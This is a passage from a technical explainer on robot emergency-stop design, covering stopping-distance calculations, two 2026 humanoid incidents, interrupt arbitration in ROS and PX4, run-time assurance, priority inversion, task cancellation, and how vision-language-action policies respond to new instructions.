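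Security measures can also cause needless stops. An expired key could halt every robot in a building at once, so someone has to manage the keys and test replacements in advance. A wired button that cuts the motor power without using the network avoids this problem, and no message can disable it, so it is worth keeping even on a robot with an excellent radio stop.

### How far the robot travels before it stops

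For a robot that brakes at a constant rate, the stopping distance is

speed × (detection time + channel delay) + speed² / (2 × deceleration).

The first part is the distance the robot covers before it starts to brake. The second is the braking distance.

For example, a robot might move at 1.5 m/s and brake at 2 m/s². A person takes 0.75 seconds to notice the danger and press a button, and the channel adds 0.1 seconds, the limit under the two-loss rule above. The robot travels 1.5 × 0.85 = 1.28 metres before it brakes and 1.5² / (2 × 2) = 0.56 metres while braking, or about 1.8 metres in total.

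The person's reaction accounts for more than 1.1 metres of that distance and the channel for 15 centimetres, so a faster radio could save 15 centimetres at most. A scanner that detected the danger in 0.1 seconds would cut the total to about 0.86 metres. A reaction time of 0.75 seconds is realistic only for someone watching the robot with a thumb near the button. If the person needs two seconds because the transmitter is in a pocket, the robot travels about 3.7 metres. A trigger based on brain signals has to pass the same test, with the decoder's delay included in the detection time.

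Doubling the speed to 3 m/s increases the stopping distance from 1.8 to 4.8 metres, since the braking distance quadruples. Slowing the robot down is often the easiest improvement. With the same person at the button and only one metre available, the robot could travel at no more than about 0.92 m/s. The effect of speed on stopping distance is also why ISO 10218-1 limits robots to 0.25 m/s in the reduced-speed mode for manual work at close range. At that speed, the same formula gives a stopping distance of 23 centimetres.

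MiR applies a similar limit when its robot has to approach an object that would otherwise trigger the scanners. While the protective fields are muted, a separate safety function cuts the power if either drive wheel exceeds 0.3 m/s. A robot with the braking rate and delays in the example would travel about 28 centimetres before stopping from that speed.

The formula needs worst-case values. A link that normally takes 10 milliseconds but sometimes 400 has a channel delay of 400 milliseconds, unless the heartbeat deadline stops the robot sooner. The deceleration should be the lowest the brakes achieve with a full load on the worst permitted floor. On a 5% downward slope, gravity reduces a deceleration of 2 m/s² to about 1.5 m/s², which lengthens the braking distance in the example from 0.56 to 0.75 metres. A walking robot needs its own measurements, because it may have to finish a step before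 it can stop.

### How far apart a person and a robot must be

The stopping distance covers only the robot's movement. A person may be walking towards it at the same time, and the sensors may misjudge where both of them are. Robots that share a workspace with people can use a method called speed and separation monitoring, in which the safety system stops the robot before the gap becomes too small. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 (2016) set out the rule for the minimum gap, and ISO has since moved this material into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2. The minimum separation distance *S* is

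*S* = *S*ₕ + *S*ᵣ + *S*ₛ + *C* + *Z*_d + *Z*_r.

The table applies the rule to a robot arm that moves towards a person at 1 m/s. The arm takes 0.1 seconds to detect the person and start braking (the reaction time *T*ᵣ), then 0.3 seconds to stop (the stopping time *T*ₛ). The last three values are assumed for the example.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *S*ₕ | How far the person moves before the robot has stopped: walking speed × (*T*ᵣ + *T*ₛ) | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m |
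| *S*ᵣ | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake: robot speed × *T*ᵣ | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| *S*ₛ | The robot's braking distance | 1 × 0.3 / 2 = 0.15 m |
| *C* | How far part of the body can reach past the sensor's boundary before the sensor detects it | 0.85 m |
| *Z*_d | Possible error in the person's measured position | 0.10 m |
| *Z*_r | Possible error in the robot's position | 0.01 m |

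The result is 1.85 metres, of which the robot's own movement accounts for only 0.25. The largest term is *C*, which can be this large when a scanner detects legs near the floor but misses an arm stretched out above them. A sensor that reliably detected hands would therefore save more space than better brakes.

Each additional 0.1 seconds of channel delay adds 26 centimetres to the separation distance, because the person and the robot are both moving. Halving the robot's speed at the same deceleration reduces it to about 1.45 metres. The robot can slow gradually as a person approaches, so that it rarely has to stop.

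The default walking speed of 1.6 m/s does not cover someone running. At 3 m/s, *S*ₕ would be 1.2 metres instead of 0.64. The rule also assumes the robot is harmless once it has stopped. For a humanoid that sits down before it loses power, *T*ₛ has to include the whole descent, and the designer has to add the space the robot could hit if it fell.

### The Beijing malfunction in August 2026

Two widely shared videos from 2026 show humanoid robots that people could not easily stop. They are useful test cases for a stop channel, but the news reports mix what the cameras recorded with guesses about the cause.

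At the World Robot Conference in Beijing, a visitor filmed a humanoid robot that had collapsed at an exhibition stand and was rolling on the floor. Staff tried to bring it under control and failed, according to RIA Novosti's *В Пекине гуманоидный робот начал валяться на полу, как "капризный ребенок"* (2026), which relays a report by the Chinese news site Cnwest. NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* describes the robot lying on its back and moving its arms and legs violently while several engineers tried to restrain it.

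The evidence that the remote control lost its connection is much weaker. NDTV writes that the link "reportedly failed" and embeds a post on X that uses the same hedge. Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* repeats the claim and embeds a similar post. Neither outlet names or cites the robot's maker, and RIA Novosti does not mention a lost connection. An incident entry from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026), attributes several malfunctions to unspecified technical failures, but its text is AI-generated. The entry also describes preparations for the events, so it may partly concern other robots.

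The video does not show why the robot fell or whether anyone pressed a stop button. The radio link could have been intact, and the robot could have fallen first and then thrashed because its balance software was still running. NDTV reports only that the staff "appeared to struggle" to power it down, and none of these reports gives the time it took.

If the link did fail, the robot did not cut its motor power when the connection was lost. If the link was working, either nobody used the remote stop in time or it did not work as expected. In either case, a second stop channel was missing, out of reach or unused. A button on the robot's back would have been underneath it, but it is unclear from the reports whether this robot had a button or where it was.

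A fallen humanoid is easier to stop safely than a standing one. It cannot fall any further, so it should cut its motor power unless a limb is trapping someone. It can do this without a working radio because it can detect its own fall. Rainbow Robotics lists a detected fall among the events that may make the RBQ stop automatically or cut its motor power.

### The kicked remote control in September 2026

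On 7 September 2026, an engineer started a humanoid robot's program during a demonstration in Shaoxing, eastern China. A few seconds later, the robot moved towards him and kicked the remote control out of his hand. He dodged another movement, picked up the remote and walked away, according to the description of the video in adn Noticias' *¿Ataque de robot humanoide?* (2026). Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme*, which cites Reuters, confirms that he avoided a second kick and was not hurt.

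The cause remains uncertain. RT en Español's *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026) reports that the developers blamed either faulty feedback in the control system or a miscalibrated motion sensor, but RT is a Russian state outlet and does not identify the developers. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026), on the site ChinaTechNews, attributes the robot to researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which the other three reports do not confirm. The robot bowed at the end, so it may have been performing a martial arts routine with the engineer standing too close. As adn Noticias points out, the footage does not show that the robot intended to attack him.

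The video shows that the robot kept moving after the remote had left the engineer's hand. A heartbeat alone would not have stopped it, because an undamaged transmitter keeps sending messages while it lies on the floor. An enabling switch would have opened as soon as he lost his grip and, if properly connected, would have stopped the robot. The reports do not say whether the remote had an emergency stop or whether he tried to use it.

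Even a perfect remote could not have prevented the first kick. If the foot moved at 5 m/s (an assumption, since the reports include no measurement) and the engineer stood a metre away, it would have reached him in 0.2 seconds, before he could react. He needed to stand outside the robot's reach, allowing for any steps it could take before stopping. A colleague standing farther away with a second stop button could have prevented the later movements.

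*Malfunction*, from heise online, describes a Unitree H1 humanoid that lashed out during a test in a Chinese factory while hanging from a frame. The engineers switched it off before it could injure anyone, and the frame let them cut the power without the robot falling on them.

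## Ranking interrupts against each other and against the task

A robot may receive several signals at once that call for different responses. While a care robot is lifting someone out of bed, it might detect a second person beside its arm just as a bystander presses the stop button and somebody else tells it to carry on. Abandoning the lift could also hurt the person in its arms. The designer has to write a rule in advance for how the arbiter handles such conflicts.

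### Fixed priority

Under the simplest rule, every source of commands has a permanent rank, and the robot obeys the highest-ranked active source. Brooks (1986) described an influential early design of this kind, the subsumption architecture, in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*. Its lowest layer kept the robot from touching objects, the next made it wander, and a third sent it to explore distant places. A higher layer could suppress a lower layer's signal and substitute its own for a fixed time.

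Brooks's ranking puts the task above the reflexes, but a stop needs the opposite order. When the robot was wandering, the second layer replaced the command to move away from an obstacle with a compromise between moving away and keeping the robot's intended heading. However, Brooks sent the halt signal from the collision detector straight to the part that drove the robot forward, and he described no way for a higher layer to suppress it. So the upper layers could choose the robot's direction but could not cancel a halt for an object directly ahead.

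However, the halt did not latch. A halt message that arrived while the robot was stationary had no effect, so a later command could still set the robot moving. Brooks reported several hours of operation without a collision, but noted that the moving obstacles were deliberately slow.

Command multiplexers in the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used open-source software collection, still use fixed priorities. A multiplexer receives speed and steering commands from several programs and passes on one set. ROS's *ackermann_mux*, for vehicles that steer like cars, gives the joystick a priority of 200, the planner 100 and test programs 10, so a person with the joystick always overrides the planner. The sample settings in ROS's *twist_mux_controller* also give each source a timeout of 0.2 seconds, after which its last command no longer counts.

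That timeout can undo a stop if a safety program holds the robot still by repeatedly sending "speed zero" at high priority. If the program crashes, its command expires after 0.2 seconds, the planner's commands get through again, and the robot drives off. To prevent this, the *ackermann_mux* package lets the designer mark an input as safety-gated, and the multiplexer sends an emergency command as soon as that input goes stale. ROS's *twist_mux* offers locks, which disable lower-priority commands.

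Neither remedy helps if another program bypasses the multiplexer and sends commands directly to the motor driver. A multiplexer is a good way to choose whether the joystick or the planner steers, but the emergency stop belongs after it, next to the motors, where it can block any command.

### How PX4 ranks responses

Ranking the sources works badly when either of two faults may be the more urgent one. A nearly empty battery matters more to a drone than a lost radio link, but a slightly low battery matters less. The PX4 autopilot therefore ranks the responses. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* lists them in order of increasing severity:

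1. *None*: ignore the fault.
2. *Warning*: send a message to the ground station.
3. *Hold*: hover, or circle if the aircraft has fixed wings.
4. *Return*: fly back to the home position.
5. *Land*: come down at the current position.
6. *Disarm*: stop the motors immediately.
7. *Flight termination*: turn off all controllers and set the outputs to preset values, which can release a parachute.

The drone's owner assigns a response to each fault, and if several faults coincide, PX4 carries out the most severe assigned response. Suppose the owner has chosen Return for a lost radio link and uses the battery setting that PX4 recommends. The table shows what PX4 does if the link fails at different battery levels.

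| Battery level | Response to the battery | Response to the lost link | What the drone does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Warning | Return | Flies home |
| Critical | Return | Return | Flies home |
| Emergency | Land | Return | Lands where it is |

The outcome can change during the flight. If the link fails while the battery is at the warning level, the drone holds its position for a set delay to give the pilot time to notice and take over, then heads home. If the charge falls to the emergency level 300 metres from home, Land replaces Return and the drone comes down there. It might land on a road, but if it kept flying it might run out of power in the air.

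The recommended setting makes this less likely by comparing the remaining flight time with the time needed to get home, and sending the drone back earlier when it is far away. But for a battery that PX4 measures itself, PX4 can estimate the remaining flight time only if the owner enters the battery's capacity, which is unset by default. Without an estimate, the early return never happens and PX4 gives no warning.

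A more severe response can be less safe. Disarm ranks above Land, but it makes a flying drone fall. Land outranks Return even when the drone is above a motorway and has plenty of charge, because the rule compares the responses and not their consequences at that spot. Owners can test combinations of faults in PX4's *Failsafe State Machine Simulation*, which runs the drone's own failsafe code in a web browser.

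### A simple controller that takes over from a complex one

The PX4 ladder responds to faults the designer has listed. A complex planner, especially one that includes a learned model, can also issue a dangerous command when no component has failed. *Run-time assurance* checks the planner's behaviour while the robot is operating and hands control to a simpler program when necessary.

The standards organisation ASTM International set out the method for drones in F3269. ASTM's *Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2021) describes five parts:

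- The *complex function* does the task, and nobody has verified it to normal aviation standards.
- The *input manager* checks incoming data for consistency.
- The *safety monitor* watches the aircraft or the complex function for misbehaviour.
- The *switch* passes one source of commands to the aircraft.
- The *recovery function* keeps the aircraft in a safe state after the monitor has moved the switch.

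Engineers also call this a Simplex architecture. According to Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, the term dates from 1998, and a 2001 account summed up the idea as using "simplicity to control complexity". The recovery function does not have to do the task, so engineers can verify a small controller that only brakes, even if they cannot verify the planner it replaces. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental.

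The monitor has to act early enough for the robot to stop before it reaches the danger. In the earlier example, the robot moves at 1.5 m/s, detects obstacles with a scanner and has a stopping distance of about 0.86 metres, so the monitor must take over while the gap is at least that wide, plus a margin for sensor error.

The calculation can be fast. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) describes a Simplex system with several recovery controllers for mobile robots. The system computes the set of states from which a given controller can still recover. Its decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds in the worst case, which adds about six millimetres of travel at 1.5 m/s.

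Handing control back is harder, because if the monitor returns control as soon as the gap exceeds 0.86 metres, the planner may drive forward again and trigger another takeover. The two controllers may then alternate several times a second. To prevent this, the designer can require a wider gap before the return, or keep the recovery function in control until a person intervenes. ASTM's 2017 edition suggested that repeated takeovers in one mission may mean the complex function is not working properly. The designer could apply this advice by latching the stop after, say, three takeovers.

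Nagarajan and colleagues explain that in every condition where the complex function may operate, the method needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the system safe. If either is missing for some condition, the designer has to add it or forbid operation in that condition. A wheeled robot on a flat floor can meet this requirement by braking. A humanoid in the middle of a fast step may have no verified recovery function, and adding a monitor would not provide one.

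The monitor also needs reliable data. If it relies solely on a learned vision system that fails to detect a person, it will register the path as clear and leave the planner in control. A laser scanner that measures distance independently is therefore more useful than a second program analysing the same camera image.

### A ladder that only a person can reset

A robot can combine these methods. The multiplexer selects a task command, the safety monitor checks it, and a ladder of responses decides what happens when any source objects. The following algorithm runs the ladder:

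1. For each phase of the task, list the possible responses from "continue" (level 0) to the safest. Fix the lists during design.
2. In every control cycle, read the level that each source requests. If a source's message is missing or invalid, use the level assigned to its failure.
3. Set the robot's level to the highest of the current requests and the level already in force.
4. If the equipment for that response is not working, use the next safer response that is available.
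5. Lower the level only when an authorised person at the robot presses reset, and never below a request that is still active. The reset must not start any movement.

In symbols, the level *L* after each cycle is

*L*_new = max(*L*_old, *r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*ₙ),

where *r*₁ to *r*ₙ are the requests. Because the rule takes a maximum, the order in which signals arrive does not affect the final level, and no source can cancel another source's request.

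For a care robot that has already raised a person off the bed, the levels might be:

- 0: continue the lift.
- 1: continue slowly.
- 2: stop and hold the person under motor power.
- 3: stop, engage brakes strong enough to hold the person, and cut the motor power.

Level 3 is safe only if the brakes can hold the load and a carer can lower the person by hand without power. The person detector also has to ignore the person in the robot's arms, or it would raise an alarm throughout every lift.

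| Event | Level requested | Level in force |
|---|---|---|
| The lift is under way | 0 | 0 |
| The detector finds a second person within reach of the arms | 2 | 2 |
| A bystander presses stop | 3 | 3 |
| Someone says "carry on" | 0 | 3 |
| The second person steps back and the alarm clears | 0 | 3 |
| A carer checks the scene, releases the button and presses reset | 0 | 0, with the robot still stationary |

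The spoken command has no effect because it requests level 0 while level 3 is in force. The speech recogniser may have got the words wrong, or the speaker may not know why the bystander pressed the button. The robot can still accept a spoken "stop", since a mistaken stop only interrupts the lift.

The level stays in force after the alarm clears, partly because the robot's response can hide the fault that triggered it. For example, PX4 keeps a motor flagged as failed until the drone disarms, because the response may stop the motor and make it look healthy again. Similarly, a robot arm that jerks because of a faulty joint sensor will look normal once it has stopped.

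Autopilots latch only some responses. ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, makes an aircraft circle by default after a brief signal loss and returns it to its previous mode when the signal comes back, according to its manual, *Plane Failsafe Function*. PX4's *Flight Termination Configuration* states that a vehicle cannot recover from termination until someone restarts it.

A full latch would be a poor choice for MiR's warehouse robot, which would need a reset each time someone crossed the aisle. It makes more sense for a care robot holding a person, where a stop that nothing can cancel by accident is worth a few unnecessary visits from a carer.

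A false alarm from any source can still leave someone hanging in the lift until a carer arrives. The designer can reduce this risk by restricting what each source may request. They might, for example, let an unreliable detector slow the lift but not stop it. Such restrictions matter for biosignals because their decoders often make errors.

The order of the levels also has to suit the phase of the task. Cutting the power may be the best response to almost anything before the robot touches the person, but halfway through a lift it is safe only if the robot has strong brakes. ASTM's 2017 edition advised designers ranking recovery functions to consider the aircraft's state, the likely outcomes and the time each recovery takes. NASA research on drones with several safety monitors included rules for when safety should outrank the mission and when human life should outrank the vehicle.

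### When people give conflicting commands

In the care robot example, two people disagree about whether the robot should stop. The algorithm gives priority to the one who pressed stop, whatever their rank, because the robot cannot tell which of them has seen the danger. Carrying on by mistake could crush someone's hand, which is much worse than the few minutes usually lost to an unnecessary stop.

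If anyone can stop the robot, a child or a confused resident could keep interrupting someone's care and leave them hanging in the robot's arms, which is frightening and perhaps painful. The robot still shouldn't ignore a button press because of who it thinks pressed it, since it could misidentify a nurse. It is better to keep unauthorised people out of the room during a lift and have a carer with the manual lowering control close by.

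If the person in the robot's arms says "put me down" and nobody has pressed stop, the robot can treat the request as a new task command rather than a stop, and lower them. If someone has already pressed stop, the request does not give the robot permission to continue. The robot should not move by itself, because whoever pressed it may have noticed a hand under the person's back. A carer can check and then lower the person manually.

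Restarting requires more authority than stopping. A remote supervisor may stop the robot but should not be able to reset it, because a camera may not show what is under the arms. If two people have pressed separate stop buttons, both buttons must be released before the reset works, as on MiR's robots. This prevents one person from restarting the robot while the other still has a reason to keep it stopped.

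Two people can also issue conflicting movement commands, for example a technician beside the robot and an operator at a screen. Averaging the commands could produce a movement that neither wanted. Designers usually give one person control at a time and require a deliberate handover. The other person can still stop the robot.

Sometimes a person and the safety system conflict. After a failsafe triggers, PX4 holds the drone in position for a delay, during which the pilot can take over by switching flight modes. Moving the control sticks doesn't work during the delay, so a nudge can't cancel the response. The F3269 standard allows a human to be either the complex function that the monitor supervises or the recovery function that takes over. For ground robots that work near people, a person should be able to choose a safer response than the automatic one, but a riskier one only through the reset.

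### Steps that should not be cut off at once

During some steps, stopping can injure someone even if the brakes work. Halfway through a transfer, a person may have their hips on the robot's arms and their legs on the mattress, and could slide off if the robot stops. A needle robot that locks its joints could hold the needle rigid while the patient breathes, so the tip cuts the moving tissue. Designers may want to protect such steps from interruption.

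An emergency stop leaves little room for this, because it has to override every other function. The designer can still choose what the stop does. For the needle, it could end the forward movement at once and let the mechanism follow the patient's breathing, so that a clinician can decide whether to withdraw the needle. For the transfer, a category 1 stop could finish moving the person onto the nearest stable support before it cuts the power. In both cases the robot responds to the button immediately but loses power later.

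The robot can finish its current step before responding to less urgent interrupts, such as a low battery warning. A protective stop falls between these cases. If the detector finds a second person near the arms, delaying the stop by two seconds might prevent a fall, but it might also let the robot hit that person. A slow, limited movement away from both people is acceptable only if the designer has shown that it is safer than stopping.

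The designer should list the protected steps in advance, and the safety controller should recognise them from its own sensors, such as load cells in the arms or a gauge of needle depth. The task planner should not be able to declare a protected step, because an error in the planner would then disable the protection against planner errors. The planner may signal that a transfer has begun, but the controller should accept the signal only if the load cell readings confirm it.

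The time limit depends on the movement the robot has to complete. If the nearest stable position is never more than 10 centimetres away and the arms move at 5 centimetres per second, the limit is two seconds plus a small allowance for braking. The safety controller starts the timer when the stop request arrives, and nothing may extend it. When the time is up, the brakes engage wherever the arms are.

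Critics can fairly object that any exemption could keep the robot from stopping when it should. A load cell that sticks at "loaded" would make the robot act as though it were always mid-transfer. Short exemptions can also add up. Suppose a robot enters a five-second protected step every six seconds, and a stop request has to wait until the step ends. A request made at a random moment has an 83% chance of falling within a protected step, and the average delay across all requests is about 2.1 seconds. During the delay, an arm moving at 0.25 m/s would travel about half a metre on average, and up to 1.25 metres in the worst case.

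PX4 makes a sensible compromise. Its disarm switch has no effect during flight in autonomous modes, so a pilot cannot drop the drone by flicking it, but a separate kill switch still stops the motors immediately. PX4's failsafe simulator also has a "Defer Failsafes" setting that lets a designer examine what happens when a response has to wait.

The objection is strong enough that designers should protect a step from interrupts only as a last resort. A wider sling or a compliant needle holder may make the step safe to interrupt without an exemption. If an exemption remains, the robot should keep at least one stop that the exemption does not affect, and the designer should calculate the stopping distance as if the exemption lasts for its full time limit.

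### How a minor process can block a stop

A correct ranking does not help if the program that carries out the stop cannot run. When programs share a computer, a scheduler decides which one uses the processor. If the camera software has a higher priority than the stop program, or if the scheduler cannot interrupt a calculation, the stop has to wait. The basic remedy is to give the stop program a higher priority than the others and use a scheduler that lets it interrupt them immediately.

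A *lock* can defeat that remedy. Programs use locks so that only one of them at a time can change shared data, such as the current motor command. Consider three programs on one processor core:

1. A low-priority logging program takes the lock on the motor command for what should be 2 milliseconds.
2. The stop program needs the same lock and has to wait.
3. The medium-priority planner does not need the lock. It interrupts the logger and calculates for 400 milliseconds.
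4. The logger resumes, finishes and releases the lock, and the stop program finally runs.

The planner has delayed a stop that ranks above it, which engineers call *priority inversion*. At 1.5 m/s, the robot travels about 60 centimetres during the delay. A test may easily miss the problem, because it occurs only when all three programs run in this order.

*Priority inheritance* shortens the wait. While the stop program waits for the lock, the logger runs at the stop program's priority, so the planner cannot interrupt it. The logger finishes within its 2 milliseconds, during which the robot moves 3 millimetres. A related method, the *priority ceiling*, raises the logger's priority as soon as it takes the lock.

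These mechanisms can contain faults. PX4 (2022) reported in the notes of a developer call that the last problem holding up version 1.13 of the autopilot was a priority inheritance bug in its operating system. The developers had found it by disarming repeatedly. A test with only one or two presses of the switch would probably have missed it.

Delays measured on an idle computer can also be misleading. The ROS documentation for *twist_mux* reports that choosing between commands always took less than a millisecond, but the test used an eight-core desktop processor running few other programs. A designer needs to know the longest delay on the robot's own computer while the cameras, planner and logging are all busy.

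The stop is safer still if it shares as little as possible with the rest of the robot. The parts of Brooks's robot exchanged messages and shared no memory, so no part could hold a lock that another needed, and each layer could run on its own processor. A modern robot can put the stop on a separate safety controller that cuts the motor power directly. That controller can also require a heartbeat signal from the main computer, which the arbiter generates after each completed cycle. If a lock blocks the arbiter, the heartbeat ends and the safety controller brings the robot to its safe state.

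## Pausing, re-routing and restarting a task

A robot that has stopped safely still has an unfinished task in its software. The room may have changed so that the robot's plan no longer works, and its gripper may be holding something. If the software resumes where it left off, the restart can be more dangerous than the event that caused the stop.

### From the interrupt to the next movement

Suppose a kitchen robot is moving plates from a dishwasher to a cupboard when someone presses stop. It has put away four plates and is holding the fifth. Before it moves again, its software has to do five things:

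1. Cancel the current action, so that no program is still trying to reach the cupboard.
2. Discard every movement waiting in a queue.
3. Record which steps are finished and what the gripper holds.
4. Check the surroundings with fresh sensor data once a person has allowed a restart.
5. Plan a new movement from the robot's present position, or abandon the task.

The record of the robot's progress should come from sensors wherever possible, because the plan may list a plate as gripped even though it slipped out when the arm braked. Some steps also need a third status, "uncertain", besides "done" and "not done". If the robot was interrupted while pouring medicine into a cup, the software cannot safely repeat or skip the step, so it should mark the step as uncertain and ask a person. Wiping a table twice does no harm, so the robot can start that step again.

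A pause keeps the old plan and continues it later. This is reasonable if the robot's sensors have covered the whole path during the stop and nothing there has changed. After an emergency stop, people usually walk up to the robot and move things, so making a new plan is the better default. Abandoning the task also takes some planning, since a robot carrying a plate, for example, still has to put it down somewhere.

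### Cancelling an action in ROS 2

ROS 2, the current generation of ROS, has a standard mechanism, called actions, for starting and cancelling long jobs. In the project's design article, Biggs, Perron and Loretz (2019) explain that a client program sends a goal to a server program, which reports its progress and finally returns a result. ROS 2's *About Actions* gives the example of a supervising program that sends a robot to a waypoint and can cancel or replace the trip while the robot is on its way.

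A cancelled goal does not end immediately. It first enters a state named "canceling", in which the server can tidy up, for instance by bringing the arm to rest. It then ends in one of three states:

| Final state | What happened | What the task program should do |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | The robot reached the goal | Mark the step as done |
| Canceled | The server stopped on request | Measure how far the robot got |
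| Aborted | The server met an error | Find the fault before trying again |

The distinction between aborted and canceled goals comes from the first generation of ROS. The ROS Wiki describes an aborted goal as one that met an error during processing, and a canceled goal as one that ended because of a cancel request. A goal can also succeed while it is being canceled, if the robot puts the plate down just as the request arrives. The task program therefore has to wait for the final state rather than assume the step failed, or it may send the arm back for a plate that is already in the cupboard.

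Cancelling a task is a poor way to stop a robot in an emergency. According to a guide from ZettaScale Labs, the client can cancel at any time, but the server determines how to honour the request. If the server checks for requests once a second, an arm moving at 0.5 m/s could travel half a metre before the server detects the cancellation. A crashed server will never respond.

The opposite mistake is to stop the motors without cancelling the action. If an emergency stop cuts the power without notifying the software, the goal may remain in the "executing" state. The server then keeps sending commands to motors that cannot move, and the robot resumes moving when the power returns. The safety controller should therefore report every stop to the task software, which then cancels its goals.

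### Halting a behaviour tree

Many robot programs organise a task as a behaviour tree, a branching structure of conditions and actions. The program runs through the tree many times a second, and an action that needs more time returns the status "running". According to ROS documentation, the BehaviorTree.CPP library has a halt() function that interrupts a running node.

A halted node becomes idle, the status of a node that has never run, so the tree holds no record of what the interrupted action achieved. A user raised this problem on GitHub in *Handle a halted node differently than a preempted node*, pointing out that SMACH, an older task tool for ROS, reports "preempted" as a separate outcome. The reply was that the library lets a program halt a running node but not preempt it. Designers using such a tree have to store the progress elsewhere, preferably before the halt clears it.

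Nav2, the navigation software for ROS 2, combines both mechanisms. The loop that runs its behaviour tree also checks for a cancel request. When it finds one, it halts the tree, and the halted nodes cancel the actions they had started.

The type of sequence in the tree affects what happens on restart. Suppose a sequence consists of "check that the cupboard is clear", "move to the cupboard" and "release the plate". After an interrupt, a sequence with memory can resume at the movement because it has already completed the check. That saves time when the early steps are slow, but the robot then relies on a check made before the stop. Safety conditions therefore belong in a part of the tree that the program evaluates on every pass.

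### Movements already waiting in the queue

Large learned policies make it harder to discard old movements. A vision-language-action policy (VLA) is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It usually outputs a block of future movements at once, called an action chunk. If the controller runs at 50 steps a second, a 50-step chunk lasts one second, and a robot moving at 0.5 m/s will travel half a metre based on one old image.

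The policies work this way because they are slow. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) reports that the policy π0 takes 76 milliseconds to generate its movements on a fast graphics card, while a controller running at 50 steps a second needs a new command every 20 milliseconds. The software therefore starts computing the next block while the robot is still executing the current one. If the computation takes *d* steps and the new block should take over at step *j*, the computation has to begin at step *j* − *d*, as *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) explains. For π0 on that card, *d* is four.

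The drawback is that the robot always acts on slightly outdated information. According to *VLASH* (2025), both the robot and its surroundings have changed by the time the robot carries out the movements, which can make its motion unstable. *FASTER* (2026) argues that work on real-time policies has focused on smooth transitions between blocks and often overlooked how fast the robot reacts.

With the set-up in *Learning High-Frequency Continuous Action Chunks in Latent Space* (2026), a robot could take up to 0.8 seconds to react to a hand in its path. The policy produces blocks of 48 action steps, and each block lasts 0.8 seconds. After 24 steps the policy begins to compute a new block, and when that block is ready, the software drops the steps whose time has already passed. If the hand appears just after the camera has taken an image, the next image follows 0.4 seconds later, and the computation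 may take up to another 0.4 seconds. At 0.5 m/s, the robot could travel 40 centimetres before the policy responds.

Dropping outdated steps keeps the movement smooth but does not make the queue safe to interrupt. An interrupt has to empty the whole queue, and the motor controller then has to brake by itself, because the block never contained commands for a controlled stop. A block that is still being computed is easy to overlook. If someone presses stop 10 milliseconds after π0 starts computing, the result arrives 66 milliseconds later and refills the queue that the stop has just emptied.

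A counter solves this problem. The software adds one to it at every interrupt and labels each block with the counter's value when computation of that block began. The motor controller rejects any block with an old label, however recently it arrived.

### Giving a learned policy a new instruction

In experiments from 2025 and 2026, interrupting such a robot by telling it to do something else often failed, even when the policy could do both tasks well separately.

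*DeRail* (2026) tested five policies that received a new instruction partway through a task. At the switch, the software discarded all queued movements and cleared the policy's stored context, so nothing explicit remained of the old task. Even so, in one set of simulated tasks, the policy π0.5 completed the new task in only 34% of trials when the instruction changed at step 25, compared with 90% at step 10. The gripper was usually closer to the old object when the instruction changed later. In the training data, a gripper close to an object nearly always goes on to grasp it, so an image of the gripper near the old object can influence the policy more than the new instruction does.

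The same tendency affects a command to stop. *DeRail* reports that a policy trained further on the instruction "remain still" often kept moving when given that instruction in the middle of a task, especially when the gripper was close to an object. Shouting "stop" at a robot controlled only by such a policy may therefore have no effect at the moment of contact.

The remedy in *DeRail* needs no retraining. The software asks the policy for two movements from the same image, one for the new instruction and one for the old, and exaggerates the difference:

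corrected movement = new + *w* × (new − old).

Suppose the new instruction produces a movement 1 millimetre to the right and the old one 2 millimetres to the left. With *w* = 0.6, the corrected movement is 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.8 millimetres to the right. This simple version raised π0's success in one simulated test from 6.7% to 35.4%. The full version also steers away from other tasks whose recorded paths pass close to the gripper, more strongly for closer paths. It reached 45.4% but took about one and a half times as long to compute each block. Because the method enlarges movements, a separate speed limit should be applied to its output.

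In *Causeway*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that a policy can often do the new task if the arm first returns to a position from which the training demonstrations approached it. Their method computes which change to the policy's internal signals would move the arm towards such a position, and applies that change until the arm is close. The policy then continues on its own. In simulation, the method raised the success rates of three policies from 3–26% to 47–65%.

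Both groups also tested a real arm:

| Method | When the instruction changed | New instruction alone | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeRail* | Step 20 | 14 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| *DeRail* | Step 30 | 8 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Wang and colleagues | During the approach | 15 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Wang and colleagues | Just before the grasp | 5 of 35 | 33 of 35 |
| Wang and colleagues | After the old task | 6 of 35 | 29 of 35 |

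The rows can't be compared fairly because the robots and tasks differed. The *Causeway* figures also combine seven pairs of tasks, with only five trials per pair at each moment. But the method helped substantially in every row.

An ordinary controller may work as well. When Wang and colleagues had an external program move a simulated arm back along a path designed by hand, wrist first, one of the policies succeeded in 73.7% of trials, compared with 64.5% using their own method. With a cruder external path, the success rate was only 47.2%. Someone has to design the path, but engineers can test a fixed retreat far more thoroughly than a change to a network's internal signals, so it is probably the better choice for a robot near people.

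If the robot is holding the wrong object for the new task, *Causeway* first opens the gripper. That works for a block just above a table, but a robot holding a full glass or a knife should set it down before letting go. If the robot already has the right object, the method keeps hold of it. The real arm carried a bowl to a shelf instead of to a plate without putting it down in between.

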